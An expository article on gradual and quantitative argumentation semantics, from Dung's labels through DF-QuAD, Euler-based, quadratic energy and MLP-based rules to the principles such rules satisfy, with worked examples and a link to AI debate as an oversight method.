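# Degrees of argument strength: gradual, weighted and probabilistic argumentation, and their use in AI debate

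## From accepted or rejected to degrees of acceptance

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. It represents a dispute as a graph in which the nodes are arguments and an arrow from one node to another means that the first attacks the second. The classical theory sorts arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided. Since about 2001, some researchers have replaced these verdicts with numbers, so that an argument can be more or less acceptable. This change is relevant to AI debate, a newer method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, often about questions whose answers are uncertain.

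### Argument graphs and their labels

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the classical theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung 1995). He defined an argument graph, which he called an "argumentation framework", as a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs (A, B), each meaning that A attacks B. The arguments are abstract, so only the attacks between them matter, not their wording, their source or the evidence behind them.

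Dung wanted to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. Speaker I blames A's government for blocking negotiations by not recognising I's government. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. Speaker I answers that A's government is a terrorist government, which attacks A's reply because it would justify withholding recognition. If the exchange stops there, speaker I has the last word and I's opening argument stands.

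This verdict comes from applying one rule repeatedly. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S of arguments if each of its attackers is attacked by an argument in S. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. Applying F to the empty set gives the arguments that nothing attacks. Applying F again adds the arguments that these defend, and so on until nothing new appears. Dung called the result the grounded extension. In the quarrel, the first application gives only I's second argument, the second gives both of I's arguments, and the third changes nothing.

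The same computation is easier to follow with labels. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin label an argument "in" if it is accepted, "out" if it is rejected and "undec" if it is undecided. A simple example is a chain of three arguments in which a attacks b and b attacks c.

1. Nothing attacks a, so a is in.
2. An argument with an accepted attacker is out. Since a attacks b, b is out.
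3. An argument whose attackers are all out is in. The only attacker of c is b, so c is in.
4. Every argument now has a label and the procedure stops. Had any remained without one, it would have become undec.

Argument b would have defeated c, but a defeats b, so c is fully accepted again. Researchers call this reinstatement. If a further argument attacks a, every label in the chain flips. In an unbranched chain, the label of the last argument depends only on whether the number of arguments before it is even or odd.

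The label undec marks arguments that the procedure can neither accept nor reject, such as two arguments that attack each other, rather than arguments of middling strength. In Dung's example, one argument concludes that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other concludes that he is not because he is a Republican. Since each attacks the other, the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, and both stay undecided regardless of how good the evidence for either is.

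### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human, who may know far less than either, picks the winner. Both are trained to win. The proposal depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question. Debaters can also split a claim into smaller ones. For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about only one number, which the judge can check. In this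 recursive form, the judge sees a single path through a tree of possible arguments that is far too large to read. In the formal model, the judge outputs one bit, true or false.

Their everyday example is a chain like the one above. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday; Bob says Bali is better; Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time; Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Working back from the last statement, the grounded labels are in, out, in, out, so Alice's recommendation of Alaska is rejected. The labels fit because each reply, if true, conclusively answers the one before it. But the labels would be the same even if Bob could say only that expedited passports usually take two weeks.

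### What a binary label loses

Suppose three studies support the claim that a reading programme raises pupils' test scores, and the largest is a trial in 60 schools. An opponent objects that two of the 60 schools sent in their scores late. The objection is true but weak, and nobody answers it because it contains nothing false to refute.

Under the grounded rule, the objection is accepted and the large trial is rejected. The trial would get the same label if its data had been invented. The effect on the claim depends on how the modeller draws the graph, because Dung's graphs have no arrow for support. If the three studies form one argument ("three studies found an effect, so there is one"), the objection attacks that argument and the case for the programme is rejected. If each study is a separate argument, two remain accepted, but the largest trial no longer adds any support for the claim.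 A sensible reader would trust the trial slightly less and the claim almost as much as before, but neither graph can represent such small changes.

*Ranking-based Semantics for Argumentation Frameworks* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2013) traced such results to assumptions in the classical theory. One is that a successful attack eliminates its target. In the paper's counterexample, one doctor argues for surgery because the patient has cancer, and another cites statistics that surgery will probably not help. The second argument weakens the first, but the doctors may still operate because a small chance is better than none. Another assumption is that one successful attack has the same effect as ten. Yet a car buyer who hears that the engine breaks down early, then that the airbags are unreliable, then that spare parts are expensive, loses some confidence each time. The classical theory also treats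 all accepted arguments as equally acceptable. In the chain of three, a and c are both accepted, although c has an attacker and a has none. Amgoud and Ben-Naim would rank a above c.

They accept the assumptions where arguments are logical formulas and attacks are contradictions, because there a single contradiction is enough to defeat an argument. They object to the assumptions in decision-making, and the same objection applies to most disputes about evidence.

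A defender of the labels could say that late scores at two schools are no attack on the trial and should be left out of the graph. This is often right, but somebody then has to decide how weak an objection must be before it is left out. The graph doesn't show that judgement of degree, and ten objections that each fall just below the threshold may matter a good deal together. A better defence is to answer the objection in the debate. A competent debater with a turn left would point out that two schools in 60 can barely move the average, which defeats the objection and reinstates the trial. The trial is then fully accepted, as if the late scores had no effect. That error is tiny here, but it would be larger if ten schools were late and the answer dealt with most of the objection but not all of it, even though the labels would be the same.

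### Where a number can go

Researchers have extended Dung's graphs in several ways. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018) list basic strengths for arguments, weights on attacks, and a support relation alongside the attack relation. Other extensions use probabilities. The late-scores objection shows how different the resulting numbers are.

- A number on an argument is its base score, the value it has before anyone counts its attackers and supporters. The objection might get 0.1 for being a minor complaint. Gradual semantics, which are rules for computing an argument's strength from the graph, start from base scores.
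- A number on an attack is a weight. The arrow from the objection to the trial might weigh 1, where a charge of fabricated data would weigh 10. Methods with an inconsistency budget treat the weight as the price of ignoring the attack.
- A probability can express doubt about whether an argument belongs to the graph, for instance because nobody has yet established that the opponent may raise it. The constellation approach works with this number. It considers each graph that results from keeping or dropping the doubtful arguments, and adds up the probabilities of those graphs in which a given argument is accepted.
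- A probability can also express how strongly someone believes an argument, and the epistemic approach uses it in this sense. A judge's credence, meaning a degree of belief in a claim, is a number of the same kind, and so are the probabilities that one AI system assigns to subclaims in prover-estimator debate, a recent variant of recursive debate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates in which human judges gave probabilities, so that a judge who had learned little from a confusing exchange could report low confidence. The reasoning was that debate stays useful for oversight even when it leaves some questions open, as long as nobody can make the judges confidently wrong.

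Whether an objection is true and how much it weakens the argument it attacks are separate judgements that are easy to confuse. A judge may be 95 per cent sure that the two schools were late but think their lateness scarcely matters. Belief in the objection is then 0.95, while the weight of its attack is close to 0. In a graph with base scores but no weights on attacks, the objection's base score has to reflect both judgements. Anyone who enters 0.95 there, thinking only of truth, gives a trivial complaint nearly the force of a refutation.

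The choice also affects how much computation is needed. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, point out that the constellation approach may require considering exponentially many graphs. Twenty doubtful arguments, for example, allow about a million combinations. Common gradual semantics need only one pass through the graph if it has no cycles.

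### From the categoriser to the quantitative bipolar graph

In 2001, Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed an early way to grade arguments, a function they named the categoriser. It gives an argument without attackers the value 1 and lowers the value of any other argument according to the number and values of its direct attackers. *Graduality in Argumentation* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) works out the values for a chain of attacks. For a, b and c above, they are 1, 1/2 and 2/3, so b loses half its value instead of all of it, and c recovers only partly. As a chain grows longer, the value of its last argument settles near 0.62.

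Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex also distinguished intrinsic from interaction-based valuations, which earlier writers had mostly used separately. An intrinsic valuation rates an argument by itself, for instance by the probability of its premises. An interaction-based valuation, like the categoriser, depends only on the argument's attackers, their attackers, and so on. Their own scheme is interaction-based, and its local version uses one function to combine the values of the direct attackers and another to calculate how the combined attack affects the target. Most gradual semantics still have this two-part structure.

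Researchers introduced support between arguments at about the same time. *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, a 2004 workshop paper, treated graphs with both attack and support, which the field calls bipolar. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's *Gradual Valuation for Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2005) brought graded values to these graphs. In 2011, Paul Dunne, Anthony Hunter and three co-authors published *Weighted argument systems*, a systematic treatment of weights on attacks.

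By then there were many formalisms with overlapping ideas and different notation. Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018), in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, gathered a good part of them under one definition. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, is a quadruple ⟨X, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where

- X is a set of arguments;
- R⁻ is the attack relation, a set of ordered pairs of arguments;
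- R⁺ is the support relation, likewise a set of ordered pairs;
- τ is a function that gives every argument a base score from some ordered scale, usually the numbers from 0 to 1.

A gradual semantics supplies a further function, σ, which gives each argument its strength on the same scale and is not determined by the quadruple. If R⁺ is empty and every base score is the highest possible, the QBAF is one of Dung's graphs. If all arguments share one base score, it is a plain bipolar graph. If R⁺ is empty and the base scores can vary, it covers the social frameworks in which users' votes set the scores.

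The reading programme example fits this definition. X contains the claim c, the studies s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the objection o. R⁻ contains the single pair (o, s₁), and R⁺ contains (s₁, c), (s₂, c) and (s₃, c). Reasonable base scores might be 0.5 for the claim, to reflect no initial view, 0.7 for each study and 0.1 for the objection. The objection now affects the claim only through s₁, and it can weaken s₁ slightly without removing it. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses the same definition, with scores from 0 to 1, for arguments in parliamentary debates.

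How much the objection lowers the argument's strength depends on the rule for σ. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, an argument with a base score of 0.5 holds that AI's effect on employment is uncertain, since automation may replace some tasks and create new roles. An argument predicting massive job losses attacks it with a score of 0.9, and two hesitant arguments, from history and from long-term studies, support it with scores of 0.1 and 0.2. It would be rejected outright under Dung's labels, which ignore the supporters. Its strength is 0.41, 0.37 and 0.19 under three well-known gradual semantics. For a fourth, modelled on neural networks, Alfano and colleagues print 0.62, which would mean that the exchange had strengthened the argument, but the formula they state gives 0.35. With that figure corrected, all four rules lower the argument's score, and the largest result is still more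 than twice the smallest.

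## How a gradual semantics computes strength

The reading programme's graph has base scores but no strengths yet. A gradual semantics has to lower the large trial's strength to reflect the objection, whose base score is 0.1, and then lower the claim's strength by a smaller amount as a result. Nearly all rules in use keep the two-part structure of Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex and differ only in the functions they apply.

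### Two functions and a single pass

Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, gave the scheme its general form. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's direct attackers and supporters into one number, the aggregate, which is positive if support prevails and negative if attack does. An influence function then computes the argument's strength from the aggregate and the base score. They call such a semantics modular because one can pair any aggregation function with any influence function that accepts its range of values. They also require that an argument without attackers or supporters have an aggregate of 0, that an aggregate of 0 leave the base score unchanged, and that a higher aggregate never produce a lower strength.

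If the graph has no cycles, one pass from the leaves to the root is enough to compute the strengths. Potyka (2018) describes the procedure in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*.

1. Put the arguments in an order in which every attacker and supporter comes before its target.
2. Give each leaf, meaning an argument that nothing attacks or supports, its base score as its strength.
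3. For each later argument, aggregate the strengths already computed and apply the influence function.
4. Stop at the root, which in a debate is usually the disputed claim.

In a graph without cycles, each argument's strength can be computed after the strengths of the arguments that affect it, and the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A graph with cycles has no such order, so the computation has to repeat until the strengths stop changing, if they do.

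*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pass with a deliberately simple rule that adds the supporters' strengths to the base score and subtracts the attackers'. In the reading example, the objection keeps its base score of 0.1 and the two smaller studies keep theirs of 0.7. The large trial gets 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The claim then gets 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.5, which is outside the scale of 0 to 1. The rules below use influence functions that keep every strength on the scale.

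In their formulas, τ is the argument's base score and σ is its strength. Its attackers have strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and its supporters have strengths y₁, y₂ and so on.

### Attacks only: the h-categorizer

Later papers call Besnard and Hunter's categoriser the h-categorizer. The original had no base scores. In 2017 Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, in *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, added them:

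σ = τ / (1 + x₁ + x₂ + …)

An argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.9 has a strength of 0.5 / (1 + 0.9), or about 0.26. Attacks can bring an argument's strength close to 0 but never to 0, and its strength can never exceed its base score.

The sum in the denominator lets several weak attackers match a strong one. Amgoud and colleagues compare two arguments in a graph where every base score is 1. The first has two attackers, each weakened to 0.5 by an attacker of its own, and the second has a single attacker at full strength. Under the h-categorizer both arguments get 0.5. If only the strongest attacker counts, the first gets 0.67 and the second 0.5. A third formula, which puts the number of attackers ahead of their strength, gives the first 0.30 and the second 0.33. The paper supports putting strength first with the example of a Fields medalist, who should outweigh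 three students who disagree, and putting number first with a contest over the most popular YouTuber, where the head count matters.

This formula doesn't work for supporters. In modular terms, its influence function is τ / (1 − aggregate), which fails once supporters raise the aggregate to 1 or more. Mossakowski and Neuhaus tried a mirror-image formula for positive aggregates, but found that strengths may not converge in graphs with cycles.

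### DF-QuAD: combining by multiplication

*Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) proposed DF-QuAD as a tool for decision support. "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free" and refers to a fault in an earlier rule, QuAD (short for "quantitative argumentation debate"). *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) still uses QuAD and states its formulas. QuAD computes one value from the attackers, τ(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…, and another from the supporters, 1 − (1 − τ)(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…. If an argument has both attackers and supporters, its strength is the average of the two values. If it has only attackers, its strength is the attack value.

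This switch can make the strength jump. With a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.9, as before, the strength is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If we add a supporter of strength 0, the support value is 0.5, and the strength becomes the average of 0.05 and 0.5, which is 0.275. That is more than five times the original strength, even though the supporter has no force.

DF-QuAD removes the jump by comparing the two sides before it touches the base score. Its aggregate is

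π = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)… − (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂)…

where a side with no arguments counts as 1. Each factor is what an argument leaves over. An attacker of strength 0.9 leaves 0.1, and a second attacker of 0.5 would leave half of that. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) writes the same operation pair by pair: strengths v and w combine to v + w − vw. Two supporters of 0.3 therefore make 0.51 and three make 0.657, so every further supporter closes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to 1 and the total never passes 1.

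The influence function is linear:

σ = τ + τπ if π ≤ 0, and σ = τ + (1 − τ)π if π > 0

An aggregate of −0.4 moves an argument's strength 40 per cent of the way from its base score to 0, and an aggregate of 0.4 moves it 40 per cent of the way to 1. This is easy to interpret, but as Potyka notes, it works only with aggregates between −1 and 1, so it cannot be paired with a plain sum.

In the reading example, the objection lowers the large trial's strength from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Subtracting each of the three studies' strengths from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.37 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.033, so the aggregate for the claim is 0.967 and its strength is 0.983. Without the objection, the claim's strength would have been 0.987. The objection reduces the trial's strength by a tenth but barely changes the claim's, which is close to what a sensible reader would conclude from two late schools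 in 60.

### Three rules that add

The Euler-based, quadratic energy and MLP-based semantics all use the sum as their aggregate:

α = (y₁ + y₂ + …) − (x₁ + x₂ + …)

The aggregate has no upper or lower limit, so the influence function has to map it back onto the scale, and each of the three does this differently.

The Euler-based semantics came from a worry about single supporters. Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, imagine someone arguing that restaurant Y must be good because restaurant X is good and both are Italian. The analogy is weak and might deserve a base score of 0.1. A supporter then points out, correctly, that the two kitchens use the same products. That helps, but the chefs may still differ, and the argument shouldn't leap to 0.9. They call such a leap a "big jump". Their semantics prevents it with the formula

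σ = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τeᵅ)

where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. If the supporter has strength 0.9, the analogy rises from 0.1 to 0.21. Under DF-QuAD it would rise to 0.91. The price is an asymmetry, which Mossakowski and Neuhaus point out: enough support can bring an argument as close to 1 as one likes, but no amount of attack can bring it below τ². An argument that starts at 0.5 can never fall below 0.25, however many objections succeed.

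Nico Potyka's quadratic energy semantics treats attack and support symmetrically. It first computes E = α² / (1 + α²), a number between 0 and 1, and then moves the argument that fraction of the way to 0 or to 1:

σ = τ − τE if α ≤ 0, and σ = τ + (1 − τ)E if α > 0

Because of the square, small differences between the sides have little effect. An aggregate of 0.1 moves the argument 1 per cent of the way, an aggregate of 1 moves it half of the way, and an aggregate of 2 moves it four fifths of the way. The strength of the restaurant analogy would rise to 0.50.

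The MLP-based semantics takes its name from the multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, noticed that such a network already works like a modular semantics. Each node adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function. If each supporter's arrow has weight 1, each attacker's has weight −1, and the bias is ln(τ / (1 − τ)), the result is

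σ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − τ) / τ) · e⁻ᵅ)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are a number divided by 1 minus that number. The base score sets the starting odds, and an aggregate of α multiplies them by eᵅ. For example, a base score of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 1, and an aggregate of 1 raises them to 2.7 to 1, which is a strength of 0.73. The restaurant analogy would end at 0.21, as under the Euler-based rule, but here attacks can bring any argument with a base score below 1 arbitrarily close to 0. On a graph without cycles, computing strengths from leaves to root is the same as running a neural network forward from input to output.

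In the reading example, all four bipolar rules give similar results for the late scores. The objection lowers the claim's strength by less than 0.004 under each rule, and the claim ends at 0.98 under DF-QuAD, 0.91 under quadratic energy, 0.89 under the MLP-based rule and 0.85 under the Euler-based rule.

### A graph on which the rules disagree

Gradual semantics disagree when one strong argument opposes several weak ones. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker of strength 0.9 and five supporters of strength 0.3 each, and a judge accepts the claim if its strength is above 0.5.

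In this example, a claim has one attacker of strength 0.9 and five supporters of strength 0.3 each. DF-QuAD computes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the attacker and (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.168 for the supporters. The aggregate is 0.1 − 0.168 = −0.068, so the claim loses about 7 per cent of its base score. The other three rules add the supporters' strengths and subtract the attacker's, which gives 5 × 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.6, so the claim ends up stronger than its base score.

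| Semantics | Aggregate | Influence function | Strength | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | −0.07 (products) | linear | 0.47 | no |
| Euler-based | 0.6 (sum) | Euler-based | 0.61 | yes |
| Quadratic energy | 0.6 (sum) | quadratic | 0.63 | yes |
| MLP-based | 0.6 (sum) | logistic | 0.65 | yes |

The influence functions don't cause the split. Each one leaves the base score unchanged when the aggregate is 0, raises it when the aggregate is positive, and lowers it when the aggregate is negative. With the base score and the threshold both at 0.5, the verdict therefore depends only on the aggregate's sign. For instance, putting DF-QuAD's aggregate into the Euler-based influence function gives 0.49, which is still a rejection. Potyka gives some influence functions a parameter that divides the aggregate by a constant. This keeps strengths closer to their base scores but doesn't change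 the aggregate's sign.

Rules that add strengths and rules that multiply them differ in how many weak arguments it takes to outweigh a strong one. In a sum, three supporters of 0.3 exactly balance an attacker of 0.9, and four outweigh it. In a product, each supporter removes only 30 per cent of what the others have left. Six supporters still leave 0.118, more than the 0.1 the attacker leaves, so it takes seven to outweigh it. With four, five or six supporters, the two kinds of rule give opposite results on the same evidence.

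Whether the sum or the product is more suitable depends on the arguments. If the five supporters are separate findings, each as informative as it would be alone, adding them up is reasonable. If the attacker is close to a refutation, it seems odd that four weak remarks should outweigh it, and the product is closer to what most people would say. A third aggregation function, "top", favours the strong argument even more, because it counts only the strongest argument on each side. Here it gives 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, the negative of what the sum gives, and with the quadratic influence function the claim drops to 0.37.

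Systems that score debates with language models compute strength in different ways. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments, while *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) pairs the sum with the quadratic influence function. On this graph, DF-QuAD gives 0.47 and the second method gives 0.63. The implementation of *ARGORA* (2026) offers sum, product and top as options. Switching between them can reverse a verdict even if the arguments and base scores stay the same.

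All four rules lower the argument's score in the employment example from Alfano and colleagues, so there is no such split. The supporters' strengths add up to only 0.3, while the attacker's is 0.9, which makes the aggregate negative whether one adds or multiplies.

### Arguments at full strength

The other examples in Alfano and colleagues are more telling. They set every base score to 1 and look for results that seem wrong.

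The simplest case has one attacker and one target. If the target starts at 1, no attack can lower it under either semantics. Under the MLP-based semantics, its odds are infinite and remain so when multiplied, and under the Euler-based semantics, 1 − τ² is 0. Avoiding base scores of exactly 1 helps only a little. A target that starts at 0.99 falls only to 0.97 under the MLP-based rule and to 0.985 under the Euler-based one, even when the attacker has full strength and nobody has answered it. This gives a debater who can get a claim's base score set close to 1 a nearly decisive advantage before the debate begins.

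DF-QuAD goes to the other extreme and gives the target 0. Alfano and colleagues object that the target's base score then makes no difference. But 0 is the right answer if full strength means that the attack refutes the target. DF-QuAD also agrees with Dung's classical theory on any graph that has no cycles or supporters and in which all base scores are 1. It gives 1 to the arguments that the theory accepts and 0 to the ones it rejects.

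A worse problem appears when we add a second attacker and one supporter, both at full strength. Nothing is left on either side, so the aggregate is 0 − 0 = 0 and the target returns to its base score of 1. The same would happen with a hundred attackers against one supporter. The problem remains when scores are just below 1, since two attackers and one supporter at 0.99 each still give the target 0.99. When each side has at least one argument scored near 1, the number of arguments on each side has almost no effect on the strength DF-QuAD computes.

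A sum counts every attacker and supporter, but the result depends only on the difference between their total strengths. Under quadratic energy, two full-strength attackers lower the target from 1 to 0.2. Adding n more attackers and n supporters, all at full strength, leaves the aggregate at −2 and the target at 0.2, so 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters have the same effect as two attackers alone. Alfano and colleagues think that when the two sides are so nearly equal, the target should stay closer to its initial strength.

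Their remedy is a new aggregate, which scales the sum down according to how contested the argument is. Write S for the total strength of the supporters, A for that of the attackers, and α = S − A as before. Then

δ = α · |α| / (S + A)

with δ = 0 if both totals are 0. In words, this is the net support multiplied by its share of all the strength on both sides. A variant divides by the larger of S and A instead of their sum. If only one side has spoken, the share is 1 and δ equals α. With 1,002 attackers against 1,000 supporters the share is about a thousandth, and so little of the −2 remains that the target keeps practically all of its base score.

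They combine δ with two influence functions. In modified quadratic energy, δ simply replaces α in the quadratic formula. The other, called drl after the "double rectified linear unit" in its definition, is new. The paper defines it by stretching the base score to a scale from −1 to 1, adding γδ, cutting off anything beyond the ends and shrinking the result back. This amounts to

σ = τ + γδ/2, cut off at 0 and 1

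where γ sets how much the other arguments count relative to the base score. With γ = 1, a single full-strength attacker lowers a target from 1 to 0.5 under both new rules. Base scores of 1 are no longer immovable, and one attack no longer wipes out its target. The table shows what happens to a target with a base score of 1 as matched pairs, each made up of one attacker and one supporter at full strength, join two attackers. The new rules appear in the version that divides by S + A.

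| Semantics | Two attackers | With 1 pair added | With 5 pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-based, Euler-based | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DF-QuAD | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Modified quadratic energy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| drl, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The rows for the new rules look sensible, but the criticisms that motivated those rules are opposites. One is that DF-QuAD's result changes completely, from 0 to 1, when one attacker and one supporter are added to a single attack, and the other is that quadratic energy's result doesn't change at all when such pairs are added. The new rules change the result by an amount between these extremes, though not always near the middle. The addition that takes DF-QuAD from 0 to 1 takes modified quadratic energy from 0.5 to 0.9.

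Ignoring matched pairs is also probably not always a mistake. Suppose an urn holds either 60 per cent black balls or 60 per cent red ones, and each ball drawn, then put back, is an argument for one of the two possibilities. Drawing two more black balls than red multiplies the odds of "mostly black" by 2.25, whether there were two draws or 2,002. Only the difference matters here, as in a sum. If the question is instead what share of the balls is black, 1,002 black draws against 1,000 red suggest almost exactly half, and the intuition behind δ works better. An argument graph doesn't show which kind of question its arguments address.

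The paper's first proposition about δ is incorrect. It states that if one argument's α is at least as high as another's, its δ is too. Two arguments with the same α would then have to have the same δ. But in the paper's own next-door example, adding one pair leaves α at −2 while δ rises from −2 to −1. The order can even reverse. One unopposed supporter at full strength gives α = 1 and δ = 1, while ten supporters against eight attackers give α = 2 but a δ of only 0.22. Differentiating the formula confirms a weaker statement, that making a supporter stronger never lowers δ and making an attacker stronger never raises it. This is the property one would want for scoring a debate, so the error is in the proposition, not the rule.

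Alfano and colleagues also ran the rules on 600 generated graphs with random base scores. They kept the net attack near −2 and increased the number of added pairs from 1 to 1,000. The change in the target's score stayed flat under the three older additive rules and shrank under DF-QuAD and the new rules. This confirms that the pattern doesn't depend on base scores of exactly 1, but the test can't show that the pattern is desirable, because the graphs copy the shape of the counterexample that motivated the new rules.

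On the graph with one attacker of 0.9 and five supporters of 0.3, the new aggregate δ is 0.6 × 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.15. The claim then has a strength of 0.51 under modified quadratic energy and 0.575 under drl, both closer to the base score than the 0.61 to 0.65 it has under the older sums. But δ always has the same sign as α, so the claim still passes the threshold, whereas it fails under DF-QuAD.

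## Principles a gradual semantics should satisfy

Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of 0.9 outweighed five supporters of 0.3 each, but under the additive rules it did not. Such examples show where two rules differ but not which one to prefer, so researchers write down general conditions, called principles, and check which rules meet them. Amgoud and colleagues list fifteen for graphs with only attacks, and most have counterparts for graphs with support. Below, τ(a) is the base score of an argument a, and σ(a) is its strength.

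### What a rule may take into account

Anonymity means that an argument's strength doesn't depend on its name. If relabelling the arguments turns one graph into another, and a becomes a′, then σ(a) = σ(a′). An argument of 0.7 with a single attacker of 0.4 must get the same strength whatever the dispute is about. Content can affect strength only through the base scores and the arrows. Mossakowski and Neuhaus don't think this is always desirable, since a rule that used premises and conclusions might give interesting results. For them, anonymity defines the class of rules being studied.

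Independence requires that if no arrow connects graphs G and H, combining them doesn't change the strength of any argument in G. Under directionality, a new arrow to x within a graph can change only the strength of x and of arguments reachable from x by following arrows. For example, if a attacks b and b attacks c, a new attack on c can't change b's strength.

The counting semantics, a published rule discussed in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), violates both principles. It divides by a number N taken from the whole graph, for instance the largest number of attackers that any argument has. An argument whose only attacker has no attackers gets a strength of 1 − d/N, where d is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With d = 0.9 and N = 1, its strength is 0.1. If somebody then adds four attackers to an unrelated argument, N becomes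 4 and the first argument's strength rises to 0.775, although none of the additions bear on it.

### How attackers and supporters move a score

An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so σ(a) = τ(a). Researchers call this principle maximality, minimality or stability, depending on whether the graphs contain attacks, supports or both. Neutrality means that an attacker or supporter of strength 0 has no effect. QuAD violated neutrality when a supporter of strength 0 raised an argument's strength from 0.05 to 0.275.

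Monotony means that adding an attacker never raises an argument's strength and adding a supporter never lowers it. In the strict form, adding an attacker with a strength above 0 always lowers the argument's strength. Under the h-categorizer, an argument with a base score of 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.4 has a strength of 0.36. A second attacker of strength 0.4 lowers it to 0.28.

Reinforcement requires that a stronger attacker weaken its target more. If a and b have the same base score and the same attackers, except that a is attacked by x and b by the stronger y, then σ(a) > σ(b). For example, the h-categorizer gives an argument with a base score of 0.25 a strength of 0.17 if its only attacker has strength 0.5, and 0.13 if that attacker has strength 0.9. Proportionality requires that, of two arguments with the same attackers, the one with the higher base score be stronger.

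Resilience requires that no attack reduce the strength of an argument with a positive base score to 0. Amgoud and colleagues have in mind debates on questions such as capital punishment, where there is no formal rule for eliminating an opposing argument. They call the principle optional. DF-QuAD violates it, because an attacker of strength 1 reduces its target's strength to 0.

Some of these conditions follow from others. Amgoud and colleagues prove, for instance, that any rule that satisfies independence, directionality, stability, neutrality and reinforcement also satisfies strict monotony for attacks.

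### Symmetry and range

Potyka's duality principle requires attack and support to have equal and opposite effects. If every attacker of a supports b, every supporter of a attacks b, and τ(b) = 1 − τ(a), then σ(b) must equal 1 − σ(a). Suppose a and b both have a base score of 0.5, and a single argument of strength 0.8 attacks a and supports b. DF-QuAD gives a and b final strengths of 0.10 and 0.90, quadratic energy gives 0.30 and 0.70, and the MLP-based rule gives 0.31 and 0.69. Each pair adds up to 1, as duality requires. The Euler-based rule violates duality because it gives 0.39 and 0.65, so support moves the score further than attack does.

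The second principle, open-mindedness, requires that enough attack can bring any strength as close to 0 as one likes, and enough support can bring it as close to 1. In modular terms, σ must approach 0 as the aggregate approaches its lowest possible value, and 1 as it approaches its highest. Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.9 and each of its attackers has strength 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers its strength to 0.50 and ten lower it to 0.01. Under the Euler-based rule, one attacker lowers it to 0.86 and ten lower it to 0.81, because attacks cannot push strength below τ², which is 0.81 here.

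Scores also depend on the aggregation function. If "top" replaces the sum, so that only the strongest attacker counts, the score under the quadratic rule stays at 0.50 however many attackers are added. The Euler-based influence function paired with "top" can't change any score by more than 0.25.

### One strong attacker or several weak ones

Suppose p and q both have a base score of 0.5. Three arguments, each of strength 0.3, attack p, and one argument of strength 0.9 attacks q. Which of the two should be stronger?

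Suppose p has more attackers of positive strength than q, but q has the strongest single attacker. Quality precedence then requires σ(p) > σ(q), while cardinality precedence requires σ(p) < σ(q), so no semantics can satisfy both. The third option, compensation, requires only that in some graph a larger number of weak attackers weaken an argument exactly as much as a smaller number that includes a stronger one.

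| Semantics | σ(p), three attackers of 0.3 | σ(q), one attacker of 0.9 | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-based | 0.38 | 0.26 | quality precedence |
| Card-based | 0.12 | 0.17 | cardinality precedence |
| h-categorizer | 0.26 | 0.26 | compensation |

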